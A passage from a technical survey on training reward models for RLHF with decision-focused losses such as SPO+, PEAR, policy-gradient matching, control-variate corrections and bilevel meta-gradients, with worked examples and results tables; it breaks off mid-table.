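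The gradient involves only two scores. It lowers the score of the response with the largest entry in the table (D for model 1, A for model 2) and raises the score of the best response, B. Where regret was flat, SPO+ falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 taken off D's score. If B's score stays at 0.7, the loss reaches zero when D's score falls to 0.35. In general, the loss is zero once the best response leads each of the others by at least half the true gap between them. Beyond that margin, errors of any size add nothing to the loss, so model 2 could score C at −50 without increasing it.

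With a single pair of responses, SPO+ becomes $\max(0,\,g-2\Delta)$, where $g$ is the true gap and $\Delta$ is the better response's predicted lead. This is a form of the hinge loss used to train support vector machines. The Bradley–Terry loss also falls as $\Delta$ grows, but it never reaches zero, and its formula for one comparison doesn't include $g$, which SPO+ requires. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the training data include all the true costs for every past problem, whereas a human comparison records only which response the annotator preferred. Applying SPO+ to a reward model would therefore require numerical ratings or a gold reward model's scores.

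Elmachtoub and Grigas also proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, minimising SPO+ minimises expected regret. The proof assumes that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, and that only one decision is best under the mean costs. Ratings that bunch near the top of a scale would violate the symmetry assumption. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, later bounded how large the excess regret can be for a given excess SPO+ loss.

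### Removing the part of the error that cannot move the decision

The model that minimises a surrogate loss can still differ from the one with the lowest regret. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) computes the gradient of regret itself, for problems in which the decision changes smoothly with the predictions. This happens when a known part of the objective is curved. In portfolio choice, for example, a penalty on risk makes the best portfolio a mixture that changes gradually as the predicted returns change.

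Their method, PEAR (projected error as regret gradient), solves the problem with the predicted costs $\hat c$ and records which constraints are binding at the solution. It then takes the prediction error $\hat c-c$, rescales it by the curvature and deletes every component that could only push the decision against a binding constraint. In symbols,

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{Regret}=P\,(\hat c-c),\qquad P=H^{-1}-H^{-1}J^\top(JH^{-1}J^\top)^{-1}JH^{-1},$$

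where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the known part of the objective and each row of $J$ is a binding constraint. The gradient of half the squared error is $\hat c-c$ itself. Regret's gradient is therefore the squared-error gradient, rescaled and with the irrelevant components filtered out. The formula is exact only while the same constraints stay binding.

In the four-response example, we can give the decision some curvature by subtracting $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared probabilities from the expected score, with $\lambda=0.5$. Model 2's best decision is then to give A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C and D none. The probabilities of C and D cannot go below zero, so the filter removes any errors on their scores. The probabilities must sum to one, so the filter also subtracts the average of the errors on A and B. Those errors are +0.1 and −0.1, so their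 average is zero and the filter leaves them unchanged. Dividing by $\lambda$ turns them into +0.2 and −0.2, and a descent step lowers A's score and raises B's. If model 2 had overrated both by 0.1, the filter would have removed both errors, just as a constant added to every score drops out of the policy gradient.

Picking a single response has no curvature, and neither do routing problems. For these problems, Lee and colleagues add a small quadratic term like the one above, but its size matters. With $\lambda=0.5$, model 1 gives D a probability of 0.8 and B the rest, and the gradient correctly lowers D and raises B. With $\lambda$ at 0.3 or less, D gets all the probability. The decision then cannot move in any direction, so the gradient is zero even though D is the worst choice. PEAR can add back a fraction of the error it has filtered out, to help training through regions where the gradient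 is weak. But it scales that fraction to the length of the surviving error, so it adds nothing when that length is zero.

Lee and colleagues compared PEAR with other methods on finding the shortest path across a 5×5 grid and on packing a knapsack with the most valuable of 100 items. A linear model predicted the costs from features. The true costs were a polynomial function of those features, so the model could represent them less accurately as the polynomial's degree increased. The table gives the average regret on the shortest-path task over five runs, as a percentage of the cost of the best path.

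| Degree of the polynomial | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 15.43 | 4.40 | 4.25 |

Both decision-focused methods cut regret by more than two-thirds at degree 8. The difference between them was much smaller than the spread between runs, which was 1.5 points for SPO+ and 1.1 for PEAR. PEAR trained in 24 to 38 seconds, SPO+ in 42 to 49, and squared error in less than 10. PEAR's lead was clearer on the knapsack task, where its regret at degree 8 with 10% noise in the costs was 0.49%, against 0.81% for SPO+ and 2.33% for squared error. But in the noise-free knapsack runs, SPO+ hit the ten-minute time limit at every degree, so unfinished training may explain part of the gap.

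On real data from a portfolio of large American companies' shares, regret fell modestly, from 90.8% with squared error to 85.4% with PEAR. PEAR's results varied by about 7 points between runs.

### From single choices to policies

In reinforcement learning the decision is a whole policy, and a learning algorithm has to find it. *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Shah et al., 2021) extended decision-focused learning to this case. In each of a group of related tasks, an agent acts repeatedly and each action can affect what happens next. Some of the rewards or transition probabilities are unknown, and a model predicts them from features such as the terrain of a wildlife park. A reinforcement-learning algorithm finds the best policy for the predicted task. Records of past behaviour in the real task, reweighted to match the new policy, then give an estimate of how well it would perform.

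To train the predictor on that estimate, Wang and colleagues need to know how the best policy shifts when a prediction changes. Let $\phi$ stand for the predicted quantities, $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $J_\phi(\theta)$ for the policy's return in the predicted task. At the best policy $\theta^*$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J_\phi$ is zero. If $\phi$ changes slightly, $\theta^*$ has to move so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives

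$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\big(\nabla^2_\theta J_\phi\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J_\phi.$$

This calculation takes a lot of computation for two reasons. It has to be done at the best policy for the current predictions, so every training step includes a full run of reinforcement learning. It also inverts the matrix of second derivatives, which has $n^2$ entries for a policy with $n$ parameters, or $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

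Wang and colleagues reduced the second computational burden by estimating the matrix from a small number $k$ of sampled policy runs. They write the estimate as a multiple of the identity matrix plus a correction built from those runs. An algebraic identity then lets them invert a $k\times k$ matrix instead of the $n\times n$ one, so the computation grows in proportion to $n$. Even on their small tasks, training with the full matrix would have taken more than a day. They also kept the ordinary prediction loss in the objective, with a weight of 0.1.

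The experiments used seven tasks of each type for training and two others for testing, with results averaged over 30 runs. In one experiment, a ranger searches a park for poachers' snares without knowing how likely poachers are to set them at each site. When the records came from near-optimal behaviour, the ordinary two-stage method scored 3.7 and the two decision-focused variants with the low-rank correction scored 4.8 and 4.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. Two cruder variants used only a multiple of the identity matrix. They scored below the two-stage method on records of both near-optimal and random behaviour, by 0.1 in three of the four comparisons and by 0.9 in the other.

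The experiment closest to fitting a reward model is a 5×5 grid in which the rewards are unknown and some squares are cliffs. The low-rank variants scored 5.5 and 4.8, against 4.2 for the two-stage method, with an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8. When the data were records of random behaviour, the differences were smaller than the uncertainty. The evidence for decision-focused learning is therefore weakest in the task with unknown rewards.

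### When plain estimation is enough

Decision-focused losses help most when the model class cannot represent the truth, because some error is then unavoidable and the loss determines where it falls. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with two roads whose travel times depend nonlinearly on a single feature. They fit one straight line per road to 20 observations. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the slower road over a range of feature values. The lines with the lowest regret fit the data very poorly, but they cross at the right feature value, so the model picks the faster road for every training observation. In their larger shortest-path experiments, the advantage of SPO+ grew as the linear model became a worse description of the costs, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

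An unbalanced dataset can have a similar effect on a flexible model. If most labels concern choices that do not affect the decision, averaging over all the labels gives the few relevant ones little influence. A decision-focused loss can increase their influence, but it cannot make up for relevant labels that were never collected.

If the model class contains the true model and data are plentiful, there is much less reason to use a special loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that least squares is also consistent, since with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor it finds the mean costs, which lead to the best decision. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) adds that, under suitable conditions, a small excess in squared error guarantees a small excess in regret, just as a small excess in SPO+ loss does.

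In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove that estimating first and optimising afterwards can reduce regret significantly faster, as data accumulate, than fitting the model directly to the decision. Their proof uses the fact that near-ties between the best decisions are not arbitrarily common in a given problem. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, the model can pick the wrong response only when that response's true reward is within $2\epsilon$ of the best one's, so it loses at most $2\epsilon$. If such near-ties occur in a share of prompts proportional to $\epsilon$, the average regret shrinks like $\epsilon^2$, so halving the prediction error quarters the regret.

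A decision-focused loss also discards information. Once B leads C by the required margin, a more exact rating of C no longer changes the model under SPO+. It still does under squared error, and this may improve the scores of other responses that depend on the same parameters. Noise also reduces the advantage of decision-focused losses over squared error. In Lee and colleagues' shortest-path task at degree 8, PEAR's regret was about a quarter of squared error's without noise, but about half (10.4% against 20.7%) with 50% noise.

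Reward models built on language models can represent far more than a linear predictor can, which favours plain estimation. But developers train them on limited and noisy preference comparisons, which leaves errors that a loss scoring the decision could still redistribute. Such a loss would probably help these models less than it helped the linear predictors in the experiments.

### When the objective changes

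A model that is accurate only where its errors would affect one decision may fail when the decision changes. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) studied this for learned dynamics models in medicine, where one doctor may care most about shrinking a tumour and another about limiting side effects. The disease behaves the same way for both, but a model tuned to the first doctor's objective may mislead the second.

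Their simplest example is an agent that moves in two directions, with true step lengths of 1.5 and 5, but whose model uses one step length for both. Decision-focused learning settles on 1.5 because the training objective depends only on the first direction, while plain estimation settles on the average, 3.25. If the objective later gives weight to the second direction, the agent using the 1.5 estimate takes much longer steps than its model predicts and falls off a cliff.

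Sharma and colleagues respond with a robust variant that searches for the model with the highest average return over a range of objectives, subject to a minimum return on the training objective. This is possible because many models can do equally well on the training objective. In the example, two models both returned 51 on the training objective but about 15 and 40 on another objective. The paper's first version, *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023), reports returns for three tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

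| Task | Method | Training objective | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions | Plain estimation | 50.0 | 224.8 |
| | Decision-focused | 51.0 | −11.0 |
| | Robust | 50.0 | 225.2 |
| Cancer simulator | Plain estimation | −12.2 | −11.7 |
| | Decision-focused | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| | Robust | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Driving a car uphill | Plain estimation | −140.5 | −155.4 |
| | Decision-focused | −144.8 | −158.3 |
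| | Robust | −140.6 | −144.0 |

The robust variant has the best average in every task and loses little performance on the training objective. But it barely beats plain estimation in the two-direction task, and in the driving task ordinary decision-focused learning does worse than plain estimation even on the objective it was trained for. Plain estimation fails badly only in the cancer simulator.

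The later version reports the cancer results as reductions in tumour diameter. For patients who can tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's treatment plans reduced the diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model's plans. With more doses, both achieved about 50%. The robust model's predictions of drug concentration were also less distorted, with a typical error of 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the decision-focused model and 0.14 for plain estimation.

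Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness when they changed the constraints after training. Squared error held up best when they swapped the start and end of the shortest path and when they allowed the portfolio to bet against shares. PEAR did better than squared error only when they reduced the knapsack's capacity.

For a reward model, the corresponding change happens during training, because each update changes the policy and therefore which errors matter. The robust variant would need a range of future policies instead of a range of objectives. Sharma and colleagues ask the user to state the range of objectives in advance, and their method computes a separate policy for each objective it samples. That is feasible in a small simulator but would take a great deal of compute with a language model.

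## Matching the policy gradient

Regret evaluates a finished decision, but a policy changes through many small gradient steps. A model used to compute those steps only has to produce the right gradient, so it can be trained with a loss that penalizes errors in that gradient. Researchers proposed such losses around 2020 for learned dynamics models.

### Origins in learned dynamics

D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, start from recorded behaviour and a known reward function. Their method takes the states and actions from the real records and uses the learned model only to predict the long-term reward that follows each action. They prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square root of a weighted average of the model's prediction errors, measured as KL divergences. The transition at step $t$ of a record has the weight

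$$\omega_t=\gamma^t\,\rho_{0:t}\sum_{l=0}^{t}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid x_l)\big\|,$$

where $x_l$ and $a_l$ are the state and action at step $l$.

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below one, reduces the weight of later steps. The importance weight $\rho_{0:t}$ is the probability of the actions so far under the current policy divided by their probability under the policy that produced the records. The sum adds the lengths of the score functions of all actions up to step $t$, because a wrong prediction at step $t$ distorts the estimated long-term reward of each of them. If the policy chose all of those actions with near certainty, their score functions are close to zero and so is the weight. Training then maximises the weighted log-likelihood of the recorded transitions.

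D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on a 5×5 grid where movement actions have opposite effects in the upper and lower halves. Their model predicted the effect of an action without knowing the agent's position, so it could be right about only one half. The starting policy was random in the upper half and deterministic in the lower half, so it could improve only in the upper half. An ordinary fit weights transitions only by how often they occur. The gradient-aware fit gave more weight to the transitions that mattered for improvement, and the resulting policies did better than those from the ordinary fit and from two model-free methods at every amount of data tested. The method also did better on a minigolf game with 50 recorded episodes and on a simulated swimming robot with 100. D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge that every iteration refits the model to all the data and that prediction errors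 compound over long simulated episodes.

Policy-aware model learning (PAML), the method in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, minimises the length of the gradient error. Prediction errors whose effects on the gradient cancel therefore add nothing to the loss, whereas a weighted sum of KL divergences penalises all of them. However, PAML needs an estimate of the true gradient, which it computes from real episodes.

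The paper also shows that an accurate model is sufficient for an accurate gradient. For a softmax policy with fixed features, the gradient error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,Q_{\max}\,B\,c\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ bounds the long-term reward, $B$ bounds the length of the feature vectors, $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error in total variation, and $c$ measures how much the states used for that average differ from those the policy visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first fraction is 9,900. The guarantee is so loose that we can infer little about the gradient from a low prediction error in practice, which is a reason to measure the gradient error directly.

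PAML's experiments gave mixed results. In environments with two or three states, where exact gradients were available, the size of the model's parameters was limited. Under tight limits, policies trained with an ordinary likelihood fit did much worse than those trained with PAML, but the gap closed as the limit was relaxed. In a linear control problem, the ordinary fit learned faster at first, but PAML did better when the observations included many irrelevant dimensions. On standard continuous-control benchmarks with neural-network models, the two methods performed about equally. The paper suggests that the neural networks may have had enough capacity that the choice of loss didn't matter, or that predicting only one step ahead was too easy to reveal a difference between the methods.

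A PAML model is fitted for one policy. The paper proves that when the policy changes, the gradient error grows by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new policy parameters. In the three-state environment, making many policy updates between refits made PAML's advantage unreliable, especially early in training. The paper suggests starting with a loss close to the ordinary likelihood loss and switching to PAML as the policy improves.

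### The same loss for a reward model

Rewards are a simpler case because the gradient error is linear in the reward error. The loss below follows from this. A single arXiv search found no language-model reward model trained with this loss, but it could have missed one.

Write $\delta=\hat g-g=\mathbb{E}[e\,s]$ for the gradient error and take half its squared length as the loss. A squared length is the inner product of a vector with itself. Writing each copy of $\delta$ as an average over its own independent prompt and response gives

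$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x,y)\,e(x',y')\;s(x,y)^\top s(x',y')\big].$$

The loss is thus a sum over pairs of responses, weighted by how often the policy produces both and by the inner product of their score functions. A small update along one response's score function changes the other's log-probability in proportion to this inner product. Errors of opposite sign cancel when the inner product is positive, as it usually is for paraphrases, and reinforce each other when it is negative. When it is zero, the two errors don't interact.

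Model 2 in the four-response example overrates A by 0.1 and underrates B by 0.1. The inner product of the score functions of A and B is −0.44. The squared gradient error is 0.0033, of which 0.0009 comes from A's error alone, 0.0008 from B's alone and 0.0016 from the interaction between them. Any loss that adds up errors one response at a time omits the interaction, which is almost half the total.

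Training the reward model requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each score, which is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat r(y)}=\pi(y)\,s(y)^\top\delta .$$

A descent step therefore lowers the score of any response that the erroneous part of the update would make more likely. For model 2, the derivatives are 0.0172 for A, −0.0157 for B, −0.0014 for C and −0.0001 for D. The step correctly lowers A's score and raises B's, but it also slightly raises C's, which was already exact. This distortion disappears as training continues in this small example, but it can remain when the policy has fewer parameters than there are responses, because the loss does not penalize errors that leave the gradient unchanged. A practical version would probably keep the Bradley–Terry loss as a second term, much as Wang and colleagues kept the prediction loss in their decision-focused objective.

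The squared length also penalises some harmless errors. If a reward model doubles every advantage, the gradient error is as long as the true gradient, but the update still points in the right direction, and GRPO's normalisation would remove the factor of two. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's gradient, so the loss should ideally measure the error after rescaling.

Some related work on language models has the same aim but uses a different loss. An appendix to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood doesn't account for the policy it will produce, and argues for choosing the reward model whose policy earns the most true reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar criterion in a theoretical analysis of neural reward models. Both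 papers evaluate a reward model by the policy it produces at the end of optimisation, whereas gradient matching evaluates it by its effect on a single step.

### Estimating the loss

The loss contains the true reward, which human feedback doesn't supply as a number. Comparisons are enough in principle, because for two independent responses to one prompt

$$g=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big].$$

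But each comparison shows only which response was preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the reward difference is small, the probability of preferring $y$ is about one half plus a quarter of that difference. Counting each win as +2 and each loss as −2 therefore gives an average roughly equal to the reward difference. For A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.2, the average is 0.199, though each label is off by about 2. For a true difference of 2, the average is only 1.52, so the estimate is biased when differences are large. Matching predicted preference probabilities to observed choices avoids that bias, but it slightly changes the target to the gradient of the probability of beating another response from the same policy.

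The noise is the more serious problem. If the rewards in the four-response example are on the Bradley–Terry scale, it takes about 330 comparisons on this one prompt to reduce the noise in the estimated gradient to the size of model 2's gradient error, and about 7,500 to reduce it to the size of model 1's, which is much smaller. Wider gaps between the rewards would reduce these numbers, and so would pooling prompts whose score functions overlap. But with pooling, errors on different prompts can cancel in the average. In PAML's experiments, comparing gradients separately for each starting state worked better than averaging them first.

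Squaring an estimate creates a bias of its own. If $\hat\delta_n$ is the average of $e\,s$ over $n$ sampled responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\delta_n\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\frac{V}{n},\qquad V=\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\|s\|^2\big]-\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The extra term penalizes rare, large errors, which the loss is supposed to discount. With four samples and exact ratings, the expected value is 0.0037 for model 1 and 0.0035 for model 2, so model 1 looks slightly worse even though its true squared gradient error is only one twenty-third of model 2's.

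The remedy is to estimate the two copies of $\delta$ from separate batches and take their inner product. Using every pair of *different* samples within one batch also works. Each copy needs its own labels, because otherwise the labelling noise is squared too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) addresses the same problem in a loss that penalizes the squared gap between a policy's average rewards on two prompts. A response used to estimate the gap would also affect its own weight in the update, so the method leaves each response out of the gap estimate that weights it.

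Storage looks prohibitive at first. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, one score function takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and a batch of 512 responses would need about 8 terabytes. The derivative above suggests a way to avoid storing them:

1. Multiply the log-probability of each response in one batch by its estimated reward error, average the results, and run a single backward pass. This gives an estimate of $\delta$, one vector the size of the policy.
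2. Move a copy of the policy a tiny distance along that vector, and measure how much the log-probability of each response in another batch changes. Dividing by the distance gives $s(y)^\top\delta$.
3. Lower the reward model's score for responses whose log-probability rose, and raise it for those whose log-probability fell, in proportion to the change.

The computation required is comparable to that of an additional policy update, but the estimate of $\delta$ goes out of date as the reward model changes. Alternatively, a random projection can compress each score function to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving inner products. These projections can be reused until the policy changes. Computation is therefore a smaller obstacle than collecting labels.

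### Correcting the update with trusted labels

Instead of retraining the reward model, a developer can leave it alone and correct the gradient. Suppose the reward model scores $N$ responses from the current policy, and a trusted source also rates $n$ of them, chosen at random. The corrected gradient is

$$\hat g_{\text{corr}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(y_i)\,s(y_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(r(y_j)-\hat r(y_j)\big)\,s(y_j).$$

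The second sum estimates the gradient error and removes it. If the ratings are right on average, the result equals the true gradient on average, however bad the reward model is. Statisticians call the reward model's score a *control variate*, a quantity that is easy to compute and correlated with one that is harder to measure, so that fewer of the harder measurements are needed.

With the correction, bias no longer matters, and the remaining noise is $V/n$ if $N$ is large. $V$ depends mostly on the squared errors, weighted by the squared length of the score function, so errors on different responses can no longer cancel. Model 2 was a much worse guide than model 1 to an uncorrected gradient step, but it is a much better control variate, with a $V$ of 0.0008 compared with 0.0142 for model 1. Ratings alone, with the average reward subtracted, would give 0.0203. A developer without a reward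 model would therefore need about 24 times as many ratings to match the precision of model 2, but only 1.4 times as many to match that of model 1.

A correction based on few labels can also make the gradient less accurate. For model 2, even a single exact rating reduces the expected squared error of the gradient. For model 1, the correction reduces that error only with more than 99 ratings, because the model's only mistake is on D, which makes up 1% of samples. A small set of ratings usually misses D, and when it does include D, the correction is too large.

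Multiplying the second sum by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 limits this risk. The expected squared error is lowest at

$$\alpha=\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+V/n}.$$

With ten ratings, this is 0.09 for model 1 and 0.98 for model 2. In practice a developer would have to estimate both quantities from the same few labels.

All these figures assume exact numerical ratings. The noise in human comparisons doesn't shrink as the reward model improves, so a correction based on single comparisons would still need hundreds of them per prompt in this example.

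### The hybrid gradient

Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, mix gradients in this way for repeated decisions such as choosing a delivery route. Their policy samples a prediction of all the costs, and a solver finds the cheapest decision for that prediction. Afterwards the learner sees only the total cost of the chosen decision, for example the travel time of the route driven but not of each road on it. One gradient multiplies this observed cost by the score function, which is unbiased but noisy. The other relies on an auxiliary model that estimates the individual costs from past feedback. The update is

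$$g^\alpha=\alpha\,g^{\text{observed}}+(1-\alpha)\,g^{\text{estimated}}.$$

In the simplest version, both gradients multiply a cost by the same score function. The mixture is then the estimated gradient plus $\alpha$ times a correction for the auxiliary model's error, as in the reward-model case.

Benslimane and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the true policy gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it. The proof requires that the auxiliary model can represent the true average costs and that the policy keeps making decisions varied enough to reveal them. Under those conditions, the best auxiliary model is the same for every policy, so its training has a fixed target even though the policy generates the data. A reward model that can't represent the true reward has no fixed target,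 because its best fit depends on which responses the policy produces.

The experiments covered choosing the 2 cheapest of 15 items, finding shortest paths, setting prices, and scheduling machines under changing electricity prices. The table gives the average cumulative regret over 30 runs, in thousands. Linear Thompson sampling is a standard method that balances exploration and exploitation by sampling from a probability distribution over the costs.

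| Method | Choosing items | Shortest path | Pricing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed costs only ($\alpha=1$) | 400 | 1,810 | 85.5 | 160,000 |
| Estimated costs only ($\alpha=0$) | 199 | 1,580 | 70.2 | 35,000 |
| Hybrid | 168 | 1,500 | 70.0 | 38,500 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 179 | 1,450 | 72.9 | 55,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the auxiliary model. Adding the unbiased gradient lowered regret by 16% when choosing items and 5% on shortest paths, and made little difference in pricing. In energy scheduling, the hybrid's average regret was higher, but by less than the standard error. When the learner could also see the cost of each selected component, using estimated costs alone gave lower average regret than the hybrid in all four tasks. This fits the formula for $\alpha$, which gives the correction less weight as the model's gradient error shrinks.

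The algorithm that Benslimane and colleagues test differs slightly from the one in the proof. They reduce $\alpha$ over time and rescale the two gradients separately before mixing them, so the mixture is no longer an exact correction. They also replace the simple estimated gradient with surrogates such as SPO+.

In this setting, the true cost of every decision is observed, whereas in RLHF a language model's response has no trusted rating unless somebody provides one. Labels from an earlier policy could help if each correction term were multiplied by its importance weight. The resulting estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning it is right on average if either the reward model or the importance weights are correct.

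*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this principle to learning from preferences. Its method doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. When that model does hold, the method is more robust than many alternatives to a wrong reward model or reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead re-weights each response in the policy update by how robust the sign of its advantage is. Two arXiv searches found no language-model method that corrects a reward model's policy gradient with a small set of trusted labels, so the idea still lacks a direct test in RLHF.

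## Training the reward through a simulated policy step

A gradient-matching loss compares two gradients at the current policy. A developer could instead let the policy take the step, measure how good the resulting policy is, and adjust the reward model to improve that result. This is a *bilevel* problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The inner problem trains the policy's parameters $\theta$ on the reward model's scores, and the outer problem chooses the reward model's parameters $\phi$ by what the trained policy achieves:

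$$\max_\phi\; F\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta J_\phi(\theta).$$

Here $J_\phi$ is the average score from the reward model, usually with a KL penalty, and $F$ is the outer objective, such as the policy's average true reward. Regret losses have the same form, with the policy as the decision.

### The one-step meta-gradient

The cheapest version replaces the whole inner problem with a single policy-gradient step of size $\eta$:

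$$\theta^+(\phi)=\theta+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\phi(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big].$$

Take one prompt and raise the score of one response $y$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. The updated parameters then move by $\eta\,\epsilon\,\pi(y)\,s(y)$. If $F$ depends only on the updated policy, it changes by the inner product of this movement with $G=\nabla_\theta F(\theta^+)$, the outer gradient at the updated policy. By the chain rule,

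$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \hat r(y)}=\eta\,\pi(y)\,s(y)^\top G,$$

and multiplying by $\nabla_\phi\hat r_\phi(y)$ and summing over responses gives the gradient for the reward model's parameters. This is the one-step *meta-gradient*. An ascent step raises the scores of responses whose score function agrees with the outer gradient, because making those responses more likely would also improve the outer objective.

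In the four-response example, let $F$ be the true average reward and let the step be small, so that $G$ is close to the true gradient at the current policy. The derivatives, divided by $\eta$, are −0.0117 for A, 0.0147 for B, −0.0029 for C and −0.0001 for D. This is the right correction for model 2, which scores A and B alike, but the derivatives are the same for model 1 and even for a perfect reward model, because the gain from a small step is linear in the scores. Gradient matching stops once the two gradients agree, whereas the meta-gradient keeps widening the gap between B and the others. The true reward after one step approaches its upper limit of 0.7 only as B's lead goes to infinity.

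The outer problem alone therefore doesn't produce a reward model with meaningful score sizes. Fixing the length of the policy step removes the incentive to inflate the scores. For small steps, any reward model whose policy gradient points in the same direction as the true gradient is then optimal. Unlike gradient matching, this doesn't penalize a reward model for doubling every advantage, which is harmless. Adding a Bradley–Terry term would also anchor the scores.

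A more basic objection is that, if $F$ is the true return, $G$ is an ordinary policy gradient, and the developer could use it to update the policy directly. Estimating $G$ takes trusted labels on responses from the updated policy. Sending $G$ through the reward model makes sense only if the reward model generalises from those labels, so that it scores responses more accurately when they are new and in later updates. A fair test would compare the meta-gradient with two simpler uses of the same labels, namely training the policy on them directly and adding them to an ordinary reward-model fit.

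The estimate is also noisy. In the four-response example, it takes about five exact ratings to reduce the noise in $G$ to the length of $G$, and about 530 to reduce it to a tenth of that length. It would take many more single comparisons to do the same.

Memory is a smaller problem for a reward model than for other learned models, because the policy gradient is linear in the scores. A developer can reuse the storage-saving method from gradient matching, with $G$ as the direction in which to move the copy of the policy. An inner problem with several steps needs more memory or compute, because backpropagation must store or recompute every intermediate policy.

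### Return or preference fit

Work on bilevel reward learning uses two different outer objectives, and papers often describe both as aligning the reward with the policy. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) includes both. For reward shaping, the outer objective is the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward. For RLHF, it is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward model on pairs of responses that the trained policy generates.

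The policy affects the second objective only by determining which pairs of responses the reward model has to predict preferences for, so the objective doesn't measure how good the policy is. Its gradient has a direct part, which improves the predictions on those pairs, and an indirect part, which changes the policy so that it generates pairs with a lower loss. The indirect part can make the policy worse, even if the reward model is perfect. A policy that always gives the best response, B, generates pairs of identical responses, so each preference is a coin toss and the loss is 0.693. A policy that gives B half the time and the worst response, D, the other half has a lower average loss, 0.664, because some of its pairs are easier to predict, but its true reward is 0.35, compared with 0.7 for always giving B. The inner problem limits this effect, since the policy must still be optimal for the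 reward model, but it doesn't remove the incentive to generate easier pairs.

If the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, the policy has no influence on the outer loss. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, point out that the two levels then separate into ordinary RLHF, in which the developer fits the reward model first and optimises the policy afterwards. They restore the link by adding the trained policy's likelihood of producing human-written demonstrations to the outer objective. Demonstrations are thus another source of trusted signal, which many developers already have from supervised fine-tuning.

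### Meta-learned reward shaping

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) presents its method, MeRLa, as bilevel optimisation for language models. MeRLa keeps an ordinary reward model and trains a two-layer network with fewer than a million parameters to correct that model's scores. The network's inputs are the prompt and response embeddings from a frozen copy of the reference policy, and the difference between those embeddings. MeRLa multiplies the network's output by 0.3 and adds the result to the reward model's score.

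The network trains on preference pairs from 64 auxiliary tasks. Its loss has three terms: the Bradley–Terry loss of the corrected score, an entropy term that rewards spread-out scores, and a "conservation" term that keeps the correction close to a form meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The network is then frozen, and GRPO trains the policy on the corrected scores.

Chu describes RLHF as the inner loop of MeRLa, but the published algorithm doesn't update the policy while it learns the correction. The outer loop measures how well the reward fits preferences on given pairs, so by Li and colleagues' argument the two levels can be solved separately. In effect, MeRLa fits a small second reward model on top of the first.

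The experiments start from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and a reward model trained on the public UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives averages over three runs. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a win rate adjusted for response length and judged by GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench is a dialogue score out of 10, MATH is accuracy on mathematics problems, and IFEval is accuracy in following instructions that a program can check. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

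| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.0% | 7.12 | 34.2% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.3% | 7.84 | 39.5% | 65.8% |
| PPO | 78.6% | 7.95 | 38.7% | 68.9% |
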